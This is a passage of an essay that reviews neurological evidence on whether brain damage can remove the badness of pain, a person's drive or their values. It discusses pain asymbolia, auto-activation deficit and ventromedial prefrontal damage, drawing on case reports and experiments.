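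The 1928 patient's thirst is a problem for this account, because drinking looks like a way of caring for one's body. Bain suggests that people may care separately about avoiding damage and about meeting their bodies' needs, and that asymbolics have lost only the concern about damage. This fits the patient, but there is little independent evidence for it. The philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont has offered several counterexamples to the link between pain and bodily care. Klein (2017) replies in *Pain, care, and the body* that the counterexamples are weak and that the link holds when properly understood.

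If Grahek is right, a person can stop finding pain bad with little change to their other values. If Klein or Bain is right, this happens only when the person also loses a broader concern for their own safety, so asymbolics are not people who value everything others do except freedom from pain.

The indifference to threats supports the broader reading. Grahek could reply that the lesion disconnects the brain's emotional systems from sight and hearing as well as touch. Bain objects that a patient with such a lesion could still understand a spoken warning and act on it out of ordinary good sense, yet five of Berthier and colleagues' six patients did nothing when warned. The objection works only if those patients understood the warning, and many asymbolics have trouble with language.

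### Whether they feel pain at all

Griffith and Kind think the case reports are too inconsistent to show that asymbolics feel pain. When Schilder and Stengel pricked the 1928 patient's left hand and asked if it had hurt, she said it had, but she didn't know what it really was. She touched her chest and said perhaps her heart hurt. Two of the ten patients from 1931 remembered the examiners inflicting pain but said they had not felt it. In 1948 Jack Rubins and Emanuel Friedman described two patients who kept denying that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood.

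Many of the patients also had aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, or could not understand spoken words. Five of the ten patients from 1931 recovered from asymbolia as their understanding of language came back. If a patient doesn't properly understand the word "hurt", their answer to "Did that hurt?" is weak evidence of what they felt.

To show that a brain lesion has removed the badness of pain, a researcher needs a patient who feels pain and doesn't mind it. Someone who feels nothing when pricked has lost a source of information about injuries, but might hate pain as much as anyone if they could feel it.

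Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, accept that the condition is rare and the reports ambiguous, but think Griffith and Kind conclude too much from this. Some patients had no aphasia and described what they felt as pain. The others often had aphasia, probably because the insula is close to important language areas and the lesions are often large. Patients would also naturally be confused about what to call an experience unlike any pain they had before. Duval and Klein concede that one English version of the 1928 patient's words, "It hurts indeed", is too emphatic, and that the German sounds more like mild surprise.

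Griffith and Kind also raise a logical objection. Grahek held that pain is by nature a compound, that asymbolics have only one component of it, and that what they feel is still pain. Those claims can't all be true if nothing counts as pain unless it has every component. Duval and Klein grant this, but suggest that pain might typically be unpleasant and still have exceptions. Similarly, humans typically have kidneys, but someone who has lost both and depends on dialysis is still human.

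Duval and Klein's account of the patients who always denied feeling pain is less satisfying. They suggest that doctors had wrongly diagnosed these patients with asymbolia. That may be true, since doctors have used the word for people who could not feel pain. But if the diagnosis requires patients to report pain, everyone with the diagnosis will report it by definition. The case then depends on how many patients clearly qualify, and the best evidence comes from the three people who took Berthier and colleagues' shock test. They recognized shocks as painful at close to the normal level but tolerated far stronger ones than most people do. "Probably" seems fair, but the evidence comes from very few people.

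### A single deficit or part of a syndrome

Duval and Klein think that settling the dispute requires deciding what kind of condition asymbolia is. It might be a specific deficit, in which one step in pain processing has failed, or one symptom of a syndrome, a cluster of problems that tend to occur together.

In their 2023 history, Klein and Duval trace this disagreement to the nineteenth century. German neurologists used "asymbolia" for a failure to connect signs with their meanings, as when a person hears a word but can't understand it. Schilder and Stengel extended the term to pain, which they thought could also lose its meaning. Meanwhile, French psychiatrists were describing patients who reacted little to pain and also felt detached from their bodies or families. In 1880 Jules Cotard wrote about a severely depressed woman who did not react to pinpricks and believed she could not die a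 natural death. Another patient, in a 1907 report, said a prick felt "as if it were being done to another person".

The choice between these views affects what counts as evidence. If asymbolia is a specific deficit, the patients' indifference to lorries and knives may be incidental, caused by damage to neighboring tissue. If asymbolia is part of a syndrome, that indifference is a central clue. The syndrome view also makes relevant cases easier to find. People on morphine often say for a while that they are still in pain but no longer mind it, and by some estimates up to 70% of people have at least one episode of feeling detached from themselves. Duval and Klein admit that these cases are messy and that reports from people on a lot of morphine are not ideal evidence.

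Schilder seems to have moved towards the broader view. In 1950 he remarked that one could speak of an "asymbolia for danger", since his patients ignored dangerous situations in general. Griffith and Kind also treat asymbolia as a symptom, but doubt that the patients have any one thing in common. They compare it to being mute, which can result from losing the larynx or from losing the ability to use language. Similarly, a patient who can't understand pain and one who can't feel it could look alike from the outside.

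There are too few patients to settle the matter, but all six in the 1988 study responded poorly to threatening gestures as well as to pain. Chance damage to nearby brain areas seems unlikely to explain this in every patient, so the syndrome view has a modest advantage, at least for those six.

### The proposed reverse case

Grahek wanted asymbolia to be half of a double dissociation. The other half would be someone who feels the unpleasantness of pain without the sensation. In *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion*, Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler (1999) described a 57-year-old man who had had a stroke in the brain area that handles touch, just behind the central groove. They heated his skin with a laser and concluded that he had lost the sensory side of pain but kept the affective side.

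According to Duval and Klein, few people have found the case convincing, because many think the man simply had pain that he could not locate well. Two other patients, described in *Hyperalgesia with reduced laser evoked potentials in neuropathic pain*, support that suspicion. They found the same kind of laser unusually unpleasant and had trouble saying where they felt it. The researchers still described both as having increased pain, so pain can evidently be hard to locate.

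Grahek's double dissociation is therefore doubtful, but one clear case of asymbolia would still show that pain can lose its badness.

### Roger and the ice water

If the insula and its neighbors produced the distress of pain, someone who had lost them on both sides of the brain should feel little or none. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues tested this with Roger, the patient mentioned earlier, in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2015). At 28 he had survived herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral brain infection that destroyed 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala. All that remained of the insula was a small island of tissue on the left side, which seemed to be disconnected from the rest of the brain. He had severe amnesia and could not smell or taste, but his intelligence, language and attention were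 normal.

Feinstein and colleagues tested him when he was 55. On four days, they put one of his hands in circulating water at 0 °C, using each hand twice. Before each cold trial they put the same hand in water at 33 °C for comparison. A curtain hid the tank, and they did not tell him which temperature was coming. They asked him to keep his hand in as long as possible but let him take it out if the pain became intolerable. He did not know that the cold trials had a five-minute limit.

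Roger moved a slider to rate the pain throughout, rating its strength in some trials and its unpleasantness in others. The researchers explained the difference by comparing strength to a radio's volume and unpleasantness to how much the noise bothers the listener. They repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because of his amnesia.

He lasted an average of 87 seconds in the cold water, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. On his shortest trial he gave up after 37 seconds, when 90% of the healthy men still had a hand in the water. His ratings reached 10 out of 10 in three trials and 8.7 in the other. In the warm water, his ratings stayed at or near zero.

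His reactions matched his ratings. In the cold water, his heart rate and sweating increased, and his face showed pain about 36% of the time, at an intensity within the normal range. He was much noisier than most people and shouted "I want it out!" on the third day. He showed no sign of pain in the warm water.

In a separate interview, Roger also showed he understood that pain doesn't always bother the person who feels it. When asked for something painful that doesn't bother him, he mentioned pricking his finger for a blood test, which he has to do because he is diabetic.

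His times fell each day, from 151 seconds to 107, 54 and finally 37. Four trials are too few to support a firm conclusion, but I would not expect this pattern in Berthier and colleagues' patients, who seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. His severe amnesia makes the pattern even more curious.

Feinstein and colleagues conclude that none of the three areas is necessary for the suffering in pain. They suspect that the areas normally help to control pain, and that Roger's distress was sometimes excessive because he had lost that control. The evidence that his distress was excessive is weaker than the evidence that he suffered, because the healthy men were 29 years old on average and his shouting might reflect poor self-restraint as well as greater pain. But his ratings, withdrawal, facial expressions and heart rate are very hard to explain if he didn't mind the cold water.

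### Cutting the cingulate to treat pain

Surgeons have sometimes deliberately destroyed a small part of one of these areas, the anterior cingulate cortex, on each side of the brain. From the 1950s, some surgeons used this operation, called a cingulotomy, to treat chronic pain that nothing else relieved. They reported that patients still felt the pain but were less anxious and distressed about it, which sounds much like asymbolia.

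Feinstein and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that most of the early studies had poor controls and that none measured how patients responded to a standard painful stimulus. The main outcome was an absence of withdrawal symptoms from opiate painkillers. In a later study, most patients said a year after surgery that their pain had improved mildly. They tended to dwell on it less, but most still had "significant levels of pain".

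Only two studies had tested a cingulotomy patient with controlled heat or cold. In both, the patient rated painful temperatures as more intense and more unpleasant after the operation, whereas the early reports would predict a loss of unpleasantness. One of the patients had schizoaffective disorder and had undergone a second brain operation, so that result is hard to interpret.

Bain's discussion of lobotomy, a cruder operation on the frontal lobes, offers a sensible way to reconcile these findings. Lobotomy patients said they no longer minded their chronic pain, but they still winced and pulled away from new pains. Bain suggests that they may have stopped worrying about their chronic pain without finding it any less unpleasant. The same may be true of patients who brood less after cingulotomy.

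Some people with larger lesions, which damage the anterior cingulate on both sides, develop akinetic mutism. They hardly move or speak, and they often seem completely indifferent to pain. The damage usually also reaches the supplementary motor area, a nearby region involved in starting movements. Because these people react to almost nothing, their lack of reaction to pain could come from a loss of drive, and it is poor evidence that pain no longer feels bad to them.

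### Why a smaller lesion might do more

Roger lost far more of these areas than Berthier and colleagues' patients did, yet he minds pain and they apparently did not. An obvious difference is that Berthier and colleagues examined people soon after their brain damage, while Roger had had 27 years to recover. Asymbolia sometimes goes away, as it did in half of the patients from 1931.

Feinstein and colleagues guess that Roger's brain reorganized to preserve a reaction vital for survival. They add that if other areas could take over, the lost ones were never strictly necessary. That is true of a brain with years to adapt, but a healthy brain may still depend on those areas from day to day. If Roger's brain did reorganize, he might have been indifferent to pain in the first weeks of his illness, and his later distress would be an example of degeneracy.

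The type of damage could matter too. In 1965 the neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that asymbolia results from a broken connection between the sensory cortex and the limbic system, a loose group of structures involved in emotion. Berthier and colleagues favored this explanation. In its simplest form, though, it wrongly predicts that Roger would have asymbolia, since most of his limbic system is gone and should be at least as cut off from his senses as it was in Berthier's patients.

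A more complicated version might work, in which the insula and cingulate help to restrain pain, and a stroke can leave part of that system running without its normal input, so that it suppresses distress all the time. Roger has almost none of the system left, so nothing would restrain his distress. This would explain why some patients laughed at pinpricks and Roger shouted at cold water, but it is a conjecture without direct evidence.

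Another possibility is that damage outside the insula caused the asymbolia. The strokes in the 1988 study often spread to the parietal operculum, a fold of cortex covering part of the insula, and to the secondary somatosensory cortex, which helps process touch and pain. Roger still has the secondary somatosensory cortex on the left, and four of the six asymbolics had damage on that side. But he has lost much of this tissue on the right, where the other two asymbolics had damage, so its loss can't easily explain all six cases.

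Roger's brainstem and thalamus, through which nearly all pain signals pass, are largely intact and may well help him feel pain. They are less useful for explaining why he differs from the asymbolics, because the asymbolics' reported damage was in the cerebral hemispheres and they could still recognize painful shocks. Feinstein and colleagues scanned Roger's brain while he was in pain to find out which areas he uses, but he moved too much for the scans to be usable.

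The remaining possibility is that some of the asymbolics did not have the condition their doctors described. Feinstein and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had replicated the finding of asymbolia after insula damage. Other patients with damage there have become more sensitive to pain, and one committed suicide because of agonizing pain after a stroke in the region. Strokes involving the parietal operculum and the back of the insula can also dull pain itself. *Sensory syndromes in parietal stroke* (1993) reports that they weakened the sense of touch, pain, temperature and vibration in the face, arm and leg on one side of the body. Asymbolia affects both sides, however, so ordinary numbness does not fully explain it.

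The cases make it likely that asymbolia is real, that it requires more than damage to the insula, and that it often fades. Roger's case is much better evidence that people can still mind pain after losing areas once thought essential to it, because his doctors knew exactly what he had lost and measured his distress in several ways. The patients who stopped minding pain also stopped protecting themselves from other dangers, so none of them clearly lost only the badness of pain. The most useful new evidence would come from testing how people with intact language and fresh strokes around the insula react to both pain and threats, within days of the stroke and again years later.

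## Severe apathy and whether valuing survives when drive is lost

People with akinetic mutism barely speak, so it is hard to find out whether anything still matters to them. Auto-activation deficit, also called athymhormia or psychic akinesia, is easier to study. Patients lose almost all self-started thought and action, but another person can temporarily restore both by prompting them, and most patients can answer questions about how they feel. If they still find things good or bad and merely fail to act, then brain damage can remove a person's drive without removing their values.

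### An empty mind and a working intellect

In the first modern case, a wasp sting in 1968 damaged the basal ganglia on both sides of a healthy young man's brain. The damage was in the striatum, which receives signals from the cortex, and the globus pallidus, which passes them on. The neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described him in *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981). His intellect and emotions were almost normal, but he had a "mental vacuum", as though he had lost whatever normally starts a train of thought. In 1984 Laplane's group called the condition "pure psychic akinesia".

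Carbon monoxide poisoning and small strokes can cause the same syndrome. Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a 19-year-old woman in Corsica who had survived carbon monoxide poisoning. One morning her parents left her on a bench in the village square for a short rest. They found her in the same place several hours later, after sunset. Another time she got badly sunburnt on the beach because she stayed where she was as the shade of her umbrella moved away. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* includes what seems to be the same beach story, and adds that she felt the heat but made no effort to escape it.

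Habib's best-known patient was a 60-year-old professor with small strokes on both sides of the brain in the head of the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. He used to start work as early as 3 a.m., and he loved gardening, reading and good food. Within a few weeks he had lost interest in all of it. He was no better seven years later, and in that time he never seemed bored. He still taught occasionally and went to board meetings, but only as a routine, and he never started a conversation. He would sit opposite his neurologist, silent and motionless, until the neurologist asked a question. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking of nothing.

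The professor's memory was intact and his intellect was still impressive. But on a card-sorting test that requires people to work out the rules themselves, he hadn't found the first rule after 50 attempts. That may be another effect of lost drive, since the test requires people to keep coming up with ideas unprompted. It could also be a separate problem with reasoning.

*Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* (2013) reports that six of 13 patients with severe apathy had a complete mental blank while awake, one had a partial blank, and the other six had none. When woken from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, four of the 13 said something had been going through their minds, compared with 92% of healthy people. Two of these four patients had blank minds during the day. The patients' dreams were short and contained nothing emotional or bizarre. The researchers think the brainstem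 stimulates the cortex during REM sleep. If so, these patients could still have thoughts when something else triggered them, even a signal from their own brainstem.

The damage is often tiny, and it isn't always in the same place. Habib argues that all these patients have a break in a loop that runs from the anterior cingulate cortex through the striatum, the globus pallidus and the thalamus, then back to the cingulate. One of his patients had a stroke in the right caudate and another several years later in the left frontal white matter. The severe apathy appeared only after the second stroke. The simplest explanation is that an intact loop on either side is enough to maintain drive. Most people with damage in the area keep their initiative. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (1994) reports abulia, a marked lack of initiative, in 28% of people with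 caudate lesions and 10% of those with lesions of the putamen or globus pallidus.

Laplane thought that the basal ganglia normally activate the frontal cortex, and that it becomes less active without them. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues (1989) scanned seven patients and found that the prefrontal cortex was less active than other parts of the brain. Habib thinks general activation is too vague an explanation. On his account, the amygdala and other structures evaluate how good or bad something is, and the loop turns that evaluation into action. He compares the loop to a gear that drives two others, one for movement and one for thinking. When the first gear stops, the other two stop too, but they still work if something else turns them.

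Habib supports this with the case of a travelling salesman who had two small strokes in the thalamus. His memory and reasoning recovered over the following year, but he still spent his days in an armchair unless someone told him to get up. If an underactive frontal cortex had caused all his problems, his apathy should have improved along with his reasoning.

### Squeezing for money

Habib's account predicts that these patients can still tell what is valuable but can't turn that into effort. Schmidt, D'Arc and colleagues tested this in *Disconnecting force from money* (2008) by asking people to squeeze a handgrip. In one task, the researchers told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, people decided for themselves, and squeezing harder won them more of the money at stake, which varied in amount.

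Meanwhile, the researchers measured skin conductance, which rises slightly when people sweat, as a sign of emotional response to the money. The participants were 13 patients with auto-activation deficit, all with damage to the striatum and globus pallidus on both sides, and 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. Parkinson's is a useful comparison because it also affects the basal ganglia, by depriving the striatum of the chemical messenger dopamine, and often causes apathy.

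The patients with auto-activation deficit and the people with Parkinson's performed similarly when the researchers told them how hard to squeeze. Their skin responses to the money were also similar. But only the people with Parkinson's squeezed harder when more money was at stake. The others used about the same force regardless of how much they could win.

These results rule out some simpler explanations. Weak muscles or a failure to understand the task would have shown up when the patients followed instructions. If the patients had stopped registering how much money was on offer, their skin should not have responded to it the way the other group's did. The failure seems to lie between registering the reward and making an effort to get it, so the patients appear to have lost drive while still valuing the reward.

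Healthy people can work harder for a larger reward without being aware of what it is. In *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (2007), Pessiglione, Schmidt and Draganski flashed pictures of coins too briefly for people to identify them. People still squeezed a handgrip harder for a pound than for a penny. So patients with auto-activation deficit may have lost something more basic than the ability to decide that a prize is worth some effort.

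Schmidt and colleagues found no difference between the patients' skin responses and those of people with Parkinson's, but this doesn't show that the patients' responses were normal, because people with Parkinson's may themselves respond weakly to reward. With 13 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

A more basic problem is that patients can sweat in response to something without caring about it. Berthier and colleagues' patients with pain asymbolia sweated normally when something hurt them, yet they didn't seem to mind. Likewise, a patient might sweat at the sight of a large banknote without being any more pleased at the chance of winning it. The skin responses suggest that the brain still distinguishes between more and less money, but they are weaker evidence that the patient still wants more.

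Depressed people can also fail to squeeze harder for more money. In *Why Don't You Try Harder?* (2011), they did squeeze harder after seeing emotional pictures, pleasant or unpleasant. They also felt they had tried harder when more money was at stake, although they hadn't. So the link from reward to effort can fail without a stroke or poisoning. Because it can also fail in people who are often miserable, the grip test alone can't show what a patient feels.

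### The man who lost his food preferences

One of Habib's own patients is hard to reconcile with the idea that valuation survives. He was a 64-year-old retired police officer with several tiny strokes in the basal ganglia. He never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any. When he ate, he seemed as satisfied with dishes he used to dislike as with his old favorites.

His indifference to the food looks more like a loss of affect, because nothing tasted better than anything else, or of valuation, because he no longer rated one dish above another. If he could get up and cook only when someone prompted him, that would be a loss of drive, but drive shouldn't matter much once the food is in front of him.

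The man may also have enjoyed some dishes more than others without showing it, since Habib judged his satisfaction from his outward behavior and his face had become almost expressionless. Asking him to choose between two plates would have been a better test, although it would not have distinguished a real preference from a memory of what he used to order.

The professor's own description is harder to dismiss. He said he did things "just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm", and that he had no appetite and ate only "by principle". Besides losing the ability to get started, he had apparently stopped enjoying what he did, but he still thought some things were worth doing, or at least that he should do them.

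Scientific American quotes a 70-year-old teacher with the same condition about her nephew's death: "It's quite tragic. Before, I would have been totally devastated." She said it was now not such a big deal. She could still judge that the death was bad, but it no longer upset her, so her valuing survived only in a narrow sense. Laplane thought that such patients' feelings had become intellectual rather than real.

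According to the same article, patients with this condition feel hunger and pain but lack the will to react. That may be true of the woman on the beach, but it doesn't fit the professor, who reported no appetite. Patients may well differ in how much feeling they keep. Le Heron and colleagues' patient, whose apathy was milder and had a different cause, lost drive but could still enjoy things.

Habib's model predicts that his patients' emotional expression will stay flat even when someone prompts them, but he allows that the emotions themselves may survive. The professor's words are evidence that his own emotions did not, unless he was wrong about what he felt.

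The evidence on whether valuing survives is mixed. The patients' bodies still respond to money, and some patients can say what is tragic or what they ought to do. But at least one may have lost his preferences, and another said he had lost his liking for everything. Damage that mainly reduces drive can evidently also reduce affect, and perhaps valuation.

### Different kinds of apathy

In 2006 the neurologists Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois proposed that apathy comes in three forms. In the emotional form, a person's feelings no longer guide what they do. In the cognitive form, the person has trouble making or following a plan. In the third and most severe form, auto-activation deficit, the person rarely starts a thought or an action. De Norena Martinez et al. (2026) still use this division.

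The division matters for any argument about values because a man with cognitive apathy might love chess as much as ever but be unable to organize the trip to his club. His absence from the club would be almost no evidence about whether a brain lesion can remove a value.

Researchers have tried to break apathy down further by treating a decision to act as weighing reward against effort. Le Heron and colleagues ask whether apathetic people care too little about rewards or are too strongly deterred by effort. Suppose someone values a walk at 6 and the effort counts against it by 4, so they go. They would stay home if the value fell to 3 or if the effort counted against it by 7, but in the second case they would still value the walk as much as before.

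Parkinson's disease has provided much of the evidence, because it is common and doctors can compare patients on and off their drugs. In *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* (2016), patients earned money by moving their eyes to a target. Larger sums usually make people's pupils widen, but apathetic patients' pupils widened less. Their eyes still moved faster when more money was on offer.

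Schmidt and colleagues found almost the opposite. Their patients with auto-activation deficit had a bodily response to money but put no extra force into getting it, whereas apathetic people with Parkinson's had a weaker bodily response but still moved faster for it. This looks like a double dissociation between valuation and drive, though it would be more convincing if both studies had used the same measures. The 2016 paper also suggests that the researchers may simply have missed a small effect of apathy on speed, because money could change pupil size by up to 59% but eye speed by only about 4%.

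A later study, *Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy* (2021), measured people's pupils both when they had to move their eyes to get a reward and when they got it for doing nothing. Apathetic patients had pupils that were less sensitive to reward, but only when the patients had to act. If they simply cared less about money, we would expect the same difference when the money was free. This suggests that their problem involves acting for a reward, rather than the reward alone.

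*Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease* (2018) suggests that apathy affected whether patients took up an opportunity, but had little effect on how vigorously they pursued it afterwards. Once apathetic patients had accepted an offer of a reward for effort, they squeezed a handgrip as hard as anyone else. Dopamine drugs made people squeeze slightly harder, whether or not they were apathetic.

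Recent work on people without brain damage also separates reward from effort. In *Fronto-motor circuits linked to effort-based decision-making and apathy in healthy subjects* (2025), researchers used brain scans and magnetic stimulation to measure connections between the frontal lobes, the basal ganglia and the motor cortex. Connections from the supplementary motor area correlated mostly with how people weighed effort, and some connections within the motor cortex correlated only with how they weighed reward. These correlations can't show that damage to one circuit would impair one kind of weighing and spare the other. In *Incentive valence differentially engages open- and closed-loop basal ganglia circuits*, Dundon, Rizor and colleagues (2026) report that the basal ganglia circuits involved in starting a movement depend on whether the incentive is positive or negative. If that is right, a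 lesion could weaken someone's drive to win money but leave intact their drive to avoid losing it. Schmidt and colleagues' grip test would not reveal this because it offered only winnings.

### Restoring effort with dopamine drugs

A pill seemed to bring back a 41-year-old man's values within about an hour, which would be surprising if his brain lesions had erased them. The man, known as KD, had had strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides. Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013) studied him from nine months after the strokes, in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*. Before the strokes, he was outgoing and enthusiastic about music. Afterwards, he lost his job, didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit, and didn't set up his music system in his new flat because he "couldn't be bothered". His intelligence was normal and he wasn't depressed.

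KD did two tasks in which he could win money by moving his eyes. In the first, a light went from red to amber to green, and he had to look at a target when it turned green. The sooner he looked, the more he won, up to £1.50, but looking too early cost him 10 pence. It takes about a fifth of a second to start an eye movement, so the only way to win a lot was to guess when the light would change. Healthy men guessed on 42% of trials, but KD on only 8%.

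That could have been caution rather than apathy. The second task had no penalties. A target appeared on the left or right, and a fast response earned money on only one side. The rewarded side changed every 10 to 14 trials. Healthy people were about 13 milliseconds faster towards the rewarded side, while KD was equally fast towards both.

Adam and colleagues then gave him a single dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. An hour later, he responded 27 milliseconds faster towards the side that paid. In the traffic-light task, his early responses rose from 14% in the first 100 trials to 43% in the last 100. The same dose made no significant difference to healthy people.

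His apathy improved moderately over the following weeks. When he stopped taking levodopa for a month, he no longer responded significantly faster for money, and his early responses largely disappeared. He then took ropinirole, a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors. He became more talkative and more interested in what was going on around him, and he found a job. His score on a measure of lost initiative and interest fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, which is in the normal range.

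The effect of money faded when KD stopped taking the drug and returned when he started another, which practice can't easily explain. But he never took a placebo, so expectations may have helped with his social life and job search. He also still had part of his globus pallidus, and the drugs might not work in someone who had lost all of it.

Adam and colleagues describe KD as having been insensitive to reward, but their results do not establish a failure of valuation. They measured only how he moved and did not record a separate response to the money, such as sweating, so he may have registered it and still failed to speed up. His rapid improvement at least slightly favors that interpretation. Adam and colleagues suggest that dopamine may have helped him learn which actions were rewarded, made effort seem less burdensome, or both.

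Levodopa doesn't help everyone with the syndrome. A 26-year-old man developed it after a heroin overdose deprived his brain of oxygen. He took up to 750 mg of levodopa a day, with no visible change. Over three years he regained much of his drive anyway, and began choosing films and going shopping by himself, but his problems with memory and planning remained. The salesman's recovery was the reverse, so drive and intellect can each return without the other.

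### Losing boredom without repeating anything

The professor showed no boredom for seven years, but he did not find one superb experience and replay it forever, as Yudkowsky's hypothetical mind without boredom would. Neither did Mr. M, the man in the title of the Scientific American article, who had a tumor pressing on his basal ganglia. He spent whole days in bed without feeling bored or impatient. Once, while swimming, he stopped mid-stroke and sank to the bottom of his pool, aware that he was drowning but not inclined to do anything about it.

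These cases are not good evidence against Yudkowsky's argument, because the patients also lost their drive. The mind he imagines has to look for a wonderful experience and then keep choosing it, and a patient who doesn't get off a bench does neither. A world run by such a patient would be dull because of the missing drive, rather than because one experience was chosen over and over.

It isn't clear that the patients have lost the capacity for boredom, either. People usually get bored when they want to be doing something and nothing available satisfies them. If the professor wanted nothing, he had no occasion to be bored, even if he would have been bored as easily as anyone once his wants returned. KD's recovery could have tested this. If he began to find empty afternoons tedious as his drive came back, he had probably kept the capacity for boredom throughout, but Adam and colleagues did not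 measure boredom.

In these cases, the loss of boredom is associated with the loss of drive. This could also mean that boredom can't be removed from a human brain on its own, perhaps because the wish for something new is part of the drive to do anything at all. But the association is the only evidence for this.

A few patients do perform repetitive acts. One of Laplane's patients had to count until he reached a multiple of nine. Another patient lay in bed counting the ceiling tiles, and others turned the lights or the television on and off. The man with the wasp sting had strong compulsions but none of the anxiety or doubt that usually goes with them. These patients evidently still have some drive, and it goes into acts with no obvious worth.

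Compulsive tile counting is a little closer to Yudkowsky's picture, but nobody has suggested that the patients do it because they enjoy it more than anything else. Scientific American speculates that the brain may be trying to fill the emptiness. Many patients have no compulsions, and Habib doesn't consider compulsions essential to the diagnosis. So losing boredom and most of one's drive doesn't reliably lead to repetition.

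A better comparison would be someone who has plenty of drive but doesn't tire of one activity. Punding comes closer to this. The word comes from Swedish amphetamine users and means long, purposeless repetition, such as sorting screws or taking apart and reassembling a radio for hours. It also occurs in some people with Parkinson's who take dopamine drugs. *Continuous force measurements reveal no inhibitory control deficits in Parkinson's disease* links these drugs to harmful behavior in pursuit of rewards, but finds that people with the disease can generally hold back a response when a task requires it. A general inability to stop is therefore not an obvious explanation for punding.

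Someone who spends all night sorting screws plainly has drive and doesn't seem bored. This suggests that people can keep repeating something long after most of us would have had enough. It doesn't show that they have lost boredom, because the drug may make the urge to continue stronger than the wish to stop. People who pund also differ from Yudkowsky's imagined mind, which repeats its favorite experience because it values nothing else more. They haven't chosen the activity as the best of everything they could do. They often know it is pointless, and may keep at it when they would rather be asleep.

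## Ventromedial prefrontal damage and concern for other people

The gap between what the patient EVR knew he should do and what he did was even wider than in people who pund. EVR was an accountant, happily married with two children, and a leader in his community. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe his life up to age 35 as prudent and responsible. Surgeons then removed a tumor from under his frontal lobes, and the operation damaged his vmPFC on both sides.

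Afterwards, he went through two divorces in two years and drifted from job to job. Despite warnings from his family and friends, he put all his savings into a home-building business with a former coworker whom the company had fired, and he went bankrupt when the business failed. Small decisions were hard too. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who published his case in 1985, described how he tried to choose a restaurant (quoted in Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023, *Economic and social values in the brain*). He would spend hours discussing each one's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management, then drive to each to see how busy it was, and he still could not choose.

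His intelligence and memory were above average, and according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he did very well on many neuropsychological tests. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* reports that patients like him still know the social norms they break.

Doctors have called this condition "pseudopsychopathy" and "acquired sociopathy" because the patients often seemed callous, impulsive and irresponsible. But EVR harmed himself at least as much as he harmed anyone else. Selfishness alone would not explain why he risked his savings with a dubious partner, so his bad judgment in his own affairs needs another explanation, whether or not he also cared less about other people.

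### Somatic markers and the card game

Damasio thought that EVR had lost the gut feelings that normally help people choose. Suppose a man once lost money to a charming business partner and felt sick about it. When someone similar offers him a deal, his vmPFC brings back some of that feeling, which inclines him against the deal before he has worked through the pros and cons. Damasio called such feelings somatic (bodily) markers. Without them, a person could list the facts about every restaurant in town and never feel drawn to one.

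Dunn and Lawrence note that the evidence for this hypothesis comes largely from one card game, the Iowa gambling task. Players draw cards from four decks without being told how much each deck wins or loses. In the standard version, each card from the two bad decks pays $100, but occasional losses total $1,250 for every ten cards, leaving players $250 worse off. Each card from the two good decks pays $50, but losses total $250 for every ten cards, leaving players $250 better off.

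Healthy people gradually switch to the good decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before they reach for a bad one. Patients with vmPFC damage tend to keep drawing from the bad decks and don't sweat beforehand. In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues reported that healthy players started choosing well before they knew which decks were better. The researchers took this as evidence that unconscious bodily signals can guide decisions.

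Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the game with healthy people and questioned them more carefully about what they knew. The players named the better decks more reliably than they chose them. If players know which decks are good, that knowledge can explain their choices without an unconscious signal.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured sweating. They added that people often fail to act on what they know, and that emotion may help them act on it. This is a reasonable defense of the idea that EVR needed feelings to act on his knowledge, but it doesn't show that healthy players choose well before they know why.

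The card game also requires players to give up an early preference, because the bad decks look better until the big losses come. Messimeris and colleagues found consistent evidence that vmPFC damage makes it harder to give up a preference when rewards change. In one kind of experiment, patients ate their fill of a food and then kept choosing the pictures that predicted more of it. People with damage elsewhere in the brain can also do badly at the card game, so a poor score doesn't show which ability has failed.

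Patients with vmPFC damage seem to enjoy rewards about as much as anyone. In gambling experiments, they gave normal ratings of how pleasant it was to win money, and combat veterans with damage on both sides reported no unusual loss of pleasure. Their preferences are less consistent over time than other people's, but they are not chaotic. Messimeris and colleagues suggest that the patients may have particular trouble when an option's value depends on how its features combine. That could help explain why EVR struggled to choose a restaurant, since a noisy room might spoil a quiet dinner but suit a party. On this account, he had kept most of his affect and his general knowledge of what is good, but was bad at working out what a particular option was worth to him at the time.

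### Sacrificing one person to save several

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known evidence that vmPFC damage changes how people think about harming others. The researchers tested six adults with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain, 12 people with damage to areas less important for emotion, and 12 healthy people. The six had full-scale IQs between 84 and 143. A clinician who did not know what the study was about rated their social emotions from interviews and their families' reports. Five had severe losses of empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth had milder ones.

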